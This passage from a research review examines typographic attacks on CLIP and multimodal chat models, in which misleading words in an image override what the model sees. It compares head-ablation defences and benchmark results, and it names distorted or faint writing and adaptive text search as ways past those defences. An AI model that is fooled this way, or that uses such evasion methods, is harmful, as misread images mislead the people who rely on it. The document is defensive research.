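A feature for ducks activates on pictures of ducks, which have similar embeddings. Clarity is low for a feature that responds to writing, because it activates on product labels, posters and watermarked photographs that otherwise have little in common. The team averages clarity over each head's features and selects heads more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. This method requires neither class labels nor images with text added.

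Clarity has a weakness, because CLIP can read and may rate two pictures as similar just because they contain the same word. To test this, the team added text to the images used for scoring. They then compared the ranking of heads by clarity with the heads' real effects, measured by suppressing one head at a time. With text from a list of only five words, the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14, so the clarity score works only if the writing in the scoring images is varied enough. When the similarities came from DINOv2, a model trained without captions, the correlations stayed at 0.59 and 0.28 with the same five words.

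#### Suppressing heads only when they are active

Always suppressing the same heads affects images that contain no text at all. The paper therefore adds a gate. It measures the length φ of what each selected head adds to the class token, and computes the average μ and standard deviation σ of this length over clean images. It suppresses the head for an image only if

$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

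For instance, if μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and θ is 1, a head that adds a vector of length 3 to the class token is two standard deviations above its average, so the gate suppresses it.

Gating helped most in ViT-bigG/14, where selection by clarity had lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by 3.3 points. With the gate, the loss was 0.4 points, but the defence was somewhat weaker on most test sets. The gated version also needs labels, because the team chose θ by measuring accuracy on attacked images.

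### Comparing the defences

Both Virginia papers compare their methods with Defense-Prefix, the trained token placed before each class name. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) train this token so that CLIP classifies attacked images correctly and its class probabilities on clean images change little.

These are the average object accuracies over the five models, in per cent. Each paper's results without a defence appear separately because they differ somewhat between papers.

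| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic set | ImageNet-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, in the random-direction tests | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| None, in the dictionary tests | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| *Dyslexify*, as published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| nTAS with random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
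| nTAS with dictionaries | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Clarity | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| nTAS with dictionaries, gated | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| Clarity, gated | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

The Disentangling column is misleading because the results for the dictionary methods and for Defense-Prefix seem to come from different selections of photographs. The dictionary results match whole numbers of correct answers out of 160 photographs, while the Defense-Prefix results match whole numbers out of 180 and are identical in both papers. The PAINT results have the same problem, with 110 photographs for the dictionary methods and 103 for Defense-Prefix.

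RTA-100 and the synthetic set allow a fairer comparison. On both sets, selecting heads with random directions works at least as well as selecting them with dictionaries, which take far more computation to train. All the methods that suppress heads also beat Defense-Prefix on average on both sets, but the order can change for individual models. With ViT-L/14 on the Disentangling photographs, Defense-Prefix gets 77.2%, against 68.3% for random directions and 60.6% for *Dyslexify*.

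#### Rerunning Dyslexify

The Virginia group also reran the search from *Dyslexify*, and its two papers report different results. The differences are largest on the Disentangling photographs:

| Result | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dyslexify*, as published | 85.0 | 60.6 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Rerun in the random-direction paper | 83.9 | 68.9 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 55.6 |
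| Rerun in the dictionary paper | 83.9 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 64.4 | 55.6 |
| nTAS with random directions | 88.3 | 68.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 72.8 |

For ViT-H/14, both reruns are 18 points below the published figure. One likely reason is that they used less data to search for heads. For the random-direction paper, Liu and colleagues used only 0.1% of ImageNet's training images so that both methods would have the same amount, while Hufe's team had used all of ImageNet-100's. *Dyslexify* reports that a much smaller sample yields nearly identical sets of heads, but the reruns suggest that Liu's sample was too small.

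The newer method's lead over *Dyslexify* depends on which *Dyslexify* results are used. Averaged over the three sets of photographs, random directions beat the same paper's rerun of *Dyslexify* by 6.8 points but the published results by only 4.6. With ViT-L/14, the published *Dyslexify* results are better than those for random directions on both RTA-100 (71.0% to 68.9%) and PAINT (76.4% to 68.9%).

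These comparisons can't show whether attribution is a better guide than attention weight, because the methods also differ in which layers they search, when they stop, how much data they use and how they suppress a head. A direct test would rank heads by their attention to text and then apply Liu and colleagues' threshold and intervention. The dictionary paper shows two heads of ViT-B/16 whose attention spread to distracting parts of an image while their attribution stayed on the text, but this example comes from a single image.

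In ViT-B/16, the head with the highest attention score is in layer 6, which Liu and colleagues don't search. The two methods may therefore suppress different heads, yet their accuracy on RTA-100 is almost the same, at 68.3% and 68.7%. If they do suppress different heads, information about the word reaches the class token through several heads, and suppressing different ones works about equally well.

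*Dyslexify* gives a total of 12 heads per layer, which could also matter here. If the search really covered only the first 12 heads of each layer, it would have missed head 13 of layer 23 in ViT-L/14. Of the features the dictionary paper shows for this model, the two with the highest text scores are in that head.

The evidence for the newer methods is less independent than it might seem from three papers, because the Virginia group wrote two of them, ran all the comparisons with *Dyslexify* and built the synthetic test set. But two separate teams agree on the more basic finding that suppressing a few late heads makes CLIP recognise many more of the objects.

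### What the scores detect

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports unusually thorough tests of its own methods in the appendix, and some of the results count against those methods.

#### Scrambled letters and blank borders

To compute nTAS, the researchers shrink each image and put a word in the resulting border. Replacing the words with scrambled glyphs barely changed the ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (the correlation of 0.978 mentioned earlier) but changed it more in ViT-H/14 (0.794). Scores computed with scrambled glyphs also predicted the effect of suppressing each head slightly better than scores computed with real words. So nTAS detects heads that respond to script, whether or not it is readable.

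In ViT-B/16, scores from blank or solid borders predicted the heads' effects about as well as scores from words, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57. Some of the heads that the method labels lexical in this model may therefore respond to anything at the edge of a picture. In ViT-H/14, borders without text gave a correlation of at most 0.175, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for script, so this model's scores depend on letters.

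The heads that nTAS finds evidently distinguish between words and transmit their meaning, even though the score doesn't test for this. When the team scored the features on images containing 100 different words, many of the text-responsive features responded most strongly to one word. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of the text-responsive features had the same word on at least half of their top ten images.

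#### Simpler ways to choose the heads

The team also compared several rankings of the heads with the effect of suppressing each head alone. These are the rank correlations:

| Ranking method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| nTAS, one encoder per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| nTAS, one encoder per layer | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Gradient attribution without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity, one encoder per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
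| Clarity, one encoder per layer | 0.494 | 0.116 |

Separate encoders improve only the clarity score, not nTAS. For nTAS, gradient attribution without a dictionary does better than either version. Even the best correlation in ViT-H/14 is about 0.4, so none of these methods predicts well how much a particular head contributes to the errors. Selecting a group of heads seems to work because the group includes enough of the important ones.

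#### Random heads

The researchers tested whether the choice of heads matters, or whether switching off any late heads would make CLIP ignore writing. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, each as large as the set chosen by clarity, and suppressed them in the same way. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Attacked" refers to ImageNet-100 pictures with added text.

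| Model | Clarity, attacked | Random average, attacked | Best random set, attacked | Clarity, clean | Random average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

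The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Some random sets did well, probably because they happened to include text-reading heads.

The last two columns help show whether CLIP uses the same parts to read text and recognise objects. Switching off a random set of late heads lowers accuracy on clean pictures by between 4 and 12 points, but switching off the chosen heads lowers it by less than one point in four of the five models. *Dyslexify* rejects any head that would push the drop past its limit, but clarity has no such rule, so the small drop here suggests that the chosen heads contribute unusually little to recognising objects. This is good evidence that much of the reading in these models passes through specialised heads.

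### The cost to legitimate reading

The ImageNet-100 tests can't measure how much useful reading the ablation costs, because most of the pictures contain no text that matters. *Dyslexify* measured it with IIIT5K, the collection of cropped photographs of single words that Radford and colleagues had used. Each model had to pick the right word from a list, first with all its heads and then without the chosen ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the shorter list:

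| Model | All heads | Chosen heads off |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 |

With a longer list, the losses were 9 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading and recommend them only where attacks are the greater risk.

All five models can still read many words with the chosen heads switched off, so information about text also reaches the class token by other routes. The models that lose the most reading ability don't gain the most protection. ViT-L lost 30 points on IIIT5K and gained 10 on the Disentangling photographs, while ViT-H lost 12 and gained 27. A better choice of heads might therefore block more attacks with less loss of reading ability.

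The Virginia group didn't test how much its method impairs reading in its CLIP models, and the dictionary paper leaves the question to future work. Switching off its heads blocks more attacks on average than switching off those from *Dyslexify*, so it may also impair reading more. The gate is unlikely to help, because it protects images without text but suppresses the heads that would read a sign when there is one.

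Defense-Prefix avoids this problem because it doesn't change the image embedding. A user can put the trained vector before the class names to identify the object, or leave it out to read the word. Azuma and Matsui report that it raised a ViT-B/32's average accuracy on three sets of photographs with physical labels from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell by 0.6 points.

These results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who knew about them. *Dyslexify* calls such a test infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to choose a word. But Qraitem and colleagues used a program to search for the text that misled a model most, and the same search could be run with the chosen heads switched off. The dictionary paper names heavily distorted or very faint writing as possible ways around its defence.

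The method in *Dyslexify* also protects only the class token, so the written word can still reach chat models that use the patch tokens.

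## Tests in chat models built on such image encoders

Chat models usually take an image encoder's patch tokens as input, so the University of Virginia group tested them with an ablation that changes those tokens too. The ablation corrected few of the errors.

### From patch tokens to the language model

A common design joins an image encoder to a language model through a small network called an adapter. The encoder turns the picture into *P* patch tokens, *z*₁ to *z*_P. The adapter *f* converts each of them into a vector of the same length as the ones the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then receives the picture and the user's question as one sequence, where *t*₁ to *t*_Q are the vectors for the question:

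$$[\,f(z_1),\ \ldots,\ f(z_P),\ t_1,\ \ldots,\ t_Q\,]$$

The language model's attention heads can take information from any image patch's position in the sequence, so the encoder doesn't have to gather everything into a single vector. If a note covers a tenth of a picture with 576 patches, about 58 of those positions represent the note directly.

Unlike the class token, a patch token starts with the pixels of its own patch, so the token for a patch covered by the note depends on the letters right from the start. Stopping the class token from attending to the patches leaves the patch tokens almost unchanged, because it could affect them only if a later head copied something from the class token back to them.

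Switching off a head at every position goes further, because it removes that head's output from all the patch tokens, but the tokens' starting values and the outputs of all the other components remain. Even switching off every late text-reading head in the encoder might therefore not stop the word from reaching the language model.

### Switching off heads in three families of models

The test questions came from RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (2025). Some questions ask about an object and others about text, and the pictures come with and without misleading words. To do well on both kinds of question, a model must read text when asked about it and ignore misleading words when asked about an object. Waseda and colleagues found that strong chat models and existing defences fail to balance these two abilities.

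Liu and colleagues tested three families of open chat models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, on easy, medium and hard sets of the multiple-choice object questions. To score the heads without a class token, they measured what each head passes to the first patch token, in the top left corner. They expected this patch to store information about the whole picture, because vision transformers are known to reuse patches with little content for this purpose. They then set the output of each selected head to zero at every position.

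The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sets for attacked pictures. The clean-picture figures come from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which tested six of the same seven models.

| Model | Clean, all heads | Attacked, all heads | Attacked, chosen heads off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | – | 63.0 | 63.9 | 0.97 |
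| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 83.7 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 1.53 |

The paper's abstract calls these gains substantial, which is hard to justify. The same method raised CLIP's object accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. In the chat models, it recovered at most about 6% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words, compared with 60% to 73% for *Dyslexify* in CLIP. The comparison is rough because the task, the encoders and the way of switching off heads all differ. Nobody has reported how the same ablation at every position would affect CLIP itself.

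The ablation did little harm either, changing accuracy on clean pictures by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

Repeated runs of the same chat model can differ by up to 0.8 points, so the gains for InternVL3.5 may be zero. Even Gemma 3 12B's gain on the hard questions varied, from 1.14 points in the first paper to only 0.25 in one of the later runs. The gain for Qwen3-VL 8B is more reliable. In the later paper, switching off the chosen heads let it answer 185 more of 9,498 attacked questions correctly. A gated version of the ablation gained slightly less but still beat the unaltered model by far more than chance would explain.

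### Why the gains are so small

Three explanations seem plausible, and more than one could be true: the word may reach the language model by other routes, the language model may give the word too much weight, or the method may have picked the wrong heads.

The written word clearly still reaches the language model after the ablation. Gemma 3 12B answered with the attack word on 48% to 53% of the attacked questions before the ablation, depending on the set, and on 47% to 52% afterwards. In both cases, about 99% of its answers were either correct or the attack word, so nearly every error was the attack word. The weight that the language model gives to the word can explain why the model answers with it instead of the correct answer, but only if the encoder has passed the word on.

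#### Chosen heads and random heads

To test the choice of heads, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* compared it with one random set of the same size from the same layers of Gemma 3 12B. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Questions | All heads | Chosen heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.76 | 94.63 | 94.31 |
| Easy | 50.69 | 51.67 | 51.83 |
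| Medium | 48.61 | 49.65 | 49.62 |
| Hard | 46.65 | 46.90 | 46.02 |

The random heads did just as well on the easy and medium questions. The chosen heads did better only on the hard ones, by 28 answers out of 3,166, which is weak evidence when there are several comparisons. So the researchers don't claim that their selection beats random heads in chat models.

This result could mean that the heads were poorly chosen, or that no small set of heads matters much in this encoder. The results on clean pictures slightly favour the second explanation. CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost an average of 11.6 points on clean pictures with random sets of late heads, but Gemma lost less than half a point with its random set. A model that receives every patch token may depend less on any few heads.

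The group ran no such comparison for Qwen3-VL, where it would be most useful because the gain is the most reliable. When the researchers trained its dictionaries a second time, they got the same heads for three of the four sets of questions and one different head for the fourth. An unlucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the small gain, but the method could still be consistently selecting poor heads.

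For InternVL3.5 8B, two training runs agreed on the heads in the shallowest selected layer but mostly disagreed in the deepest, where only a quarter of the heads that either run chose were chosen by both. The researchers suggest that this encoder may have no localised text-reading circuit. They also suggest that InternVL3.5 gained nothing because it was more robust to begin with. That explanation doesn't fit their own figures, since Qwen3-VL 8B was more robust and gained the most of the three models they compared in detail.

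#### Features that respond to text

The later paper also looked for text features inside the encoders of Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It trained a dictionary on each encoder's heads, as it had done for CLIP, and for a few features showed the natural images that activated each one most strongly. In all three encoders, the top text features responded to signs, advertisements, watermarks, menus and product labels, and the attribution fell on the writing. One feature in InternVL3.5 responded to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, lettering engraved on bottles and stamped metal.

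These encoders contain features much like those in CLIP, but a head can respond clearly to writing without being needed for the error. The two InternVL3.5 features shown have higher text scores than the two from Qwen3-VL (0.87 and 0.82 compared with 0.78 and 0.77), yet switching off the selected heads in InternVL3.5 changed nothing.

#### Tests that could separate the explanations

RIO-Bench's questions about text could provide a better test. If a model could still answer them with the chosen heads switched off, enough information about the written word would be reaching the answer without those heads. Neither paper reports this test. The group could also switch off the heads of a chat model one at a time, as it did in CLIP, and then remove together those with the largest measured effects. If removing even these heads made little difference, poor selection would be an unlikely explanation,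 and information about the word would have to be reaching the answer through many paths in the model.

Testing the effect of the language model requires holding the encoder fixed. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested come close to this, since they share an encoder, and the one with the largest language model was much harder to fool. In the RIO-Bench results, however, size made little difference. InternVL3.5 loses 37 points to the attack with 8 billion parameters and 39 with 14 billion, while Gemma 3 loses 49 with 4 billion and 46 with 12 billion.

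### Multimodal neurons in a language model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for where a captioning model converts visual information into language. Their model combined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without captions. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converted BEIT's 196 patch tokens into inputs for GPT-J, which stayed frozen.

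The translation from picture to words must happen inside GPT-J, because the model's captions described the pictures even though its inputs didn't resemble relevant words. If this layer did the translating, a patch showing a horse would arrive in GPT-J as something close to the word "horse". For 1,000 images, the team found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each converted patch. They then scored how well these entries matched the image using CLIPScore, a measure based on CLIP's similarity between images and texts. The converted patches scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22), while the model's captions scored 23.62.

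They then searched GPT-J's MLPs for neurons that contribute to the first noun in a caption. They scored each neuron by multiplying its value at an image patch by the gradient of the noun's score with respect to that value, the same approximation Dreyer and colleagues used for sparse features. To see which words a neuron promotes, they passed its output weights through GPT-J's final layer, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next piece of text. One neuron in layer 14 is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For about half of the high-scoring neurons, this method gave mostly recognisable English words. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

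For the causal test, the team switched off neurons in order of their scores. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the model's MLP neurons, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing as many random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The effect is therefore concentrated, but not in a handful of neurons. The scores were computed for that same noun, so the probability should fall if the approximation worked at all. The evidence that the neurons respond to the picture comes from another test. In all 12 object categories the team examined, the neurons' active areas matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons did.

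#### Where image and word meet

CLIP's multimodal neurons are in its image encoder. In Schwettmann's model, the encoder was trained without captions, and the connection between pictures and words forms in the language model. A chat model with a CLIP-like encoder could make this connection in both places. The word "iPod" on a note might shift the encoder's patch tokens toward the meaning of an iPod, and neurons in the language model might then use those tokens to make the answer "iPod" more likely. Repairing the encoder would not change what those later neurons do.

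Schwettmann and colleagues don't show that this happens. They studied one model and didn't test pictures with misleading writing, and the neurons they found promote words in the answer, not words in the picture. One could test for the effect directly by showing a model an apple with a note reading "iPod", finding the neurons that raise the score of "iPod", and checking whether they are active at the note's patches and whether removing them restores "apple". The finding that patches don't resemble words also depends on comparing them with the nearest vocabulary entries, and the researchers acknowledge that the spaces involved are still poorly understood.

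### Current models and conflicting signs

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 chat models on 5,111 photographs, many of them street views, by asking where each one was taken. An image-editing model made four more versions of each photograph: one with selected text removed, one with that text replaced by text that suited the place, one with unrelated text in its place, and one with text that pointed somewhere else, such as a place name from another continent. The chat models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all three of which now have successors.

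The median error was 282 km with the original signs and 1,347 km with the conflicting signs. Compared with the same scene without the text, suitable replacements reduced the average error by 379 km, while unrelated text increased it by 959 km and conflicting text by 1,577 km. The unrelated text may also have been a geographical clue, because the instructions for generating it asked for a different language or script.

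The conflicting signs also moved the answers toward the places they named. For the 1,732 photographs where the false location could be found on a map, 6.5% to 20.1% of answers, depending on the model, fell within 50 km of it. On average, every model's answers moved closer to the false location, but this happened in only 45% to 61% of the photographs for each model, so large shifts in some photographs account for much of the average.

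Trusting a street sign is more reasonable than trusting a note on an apple, since a sign often identifies a location better than the buildings do. All 20 models located the original photographs more accurately than versions without the selected text. The test also required models to answer without written reasoning, and models that can reason first might notice more of the conflicts.

Larger models weren't always more robust here either. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL located the original photographs better than the 30-billion one but did worse with conflicting signs. Li and colleagues suggest that language models learn such strong representations of place names from text that a name can outweigh less direct visual evidence. If so, part of the problem lies in the language model, but their test records only the models' answers, so it can't show which component is responsible.

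Warning the models about possible conflicts didn't reliably help. It raised the share of conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected from 14.2% to 49.0%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's share from 32.8% to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and locating the photograph.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) suggests that the form of a text affects how much weight chat models give it. The study gave 13 models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, either as typed text or as a picture of the same text. The models followed the passage more readily when it came as a picture. Because the words were the same in both forms, their meaning alone can't explain the difference, though the passages conflicted with the models' knowledge rather than with an object in the picture. When a typed passage and a pictured one contradicted each other,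 the preference varied with the order of the inputs, the model and the dataset.

When an image contains two written texts, current models can also favour one almost completely. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models usually read sharply outlined letters but almost never read the softly shaded letters beneath them, which people could read.

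Training seems more promising than warnings. Lee and colleagues had moderate success with fine-tuning on examples, but most of the other remedies they tried failed. *Read or Ignore?* proposes a defence that learns from data when to use the text in a picture and when to ignore it, which isn't possible by switching off a fixed set of heads.
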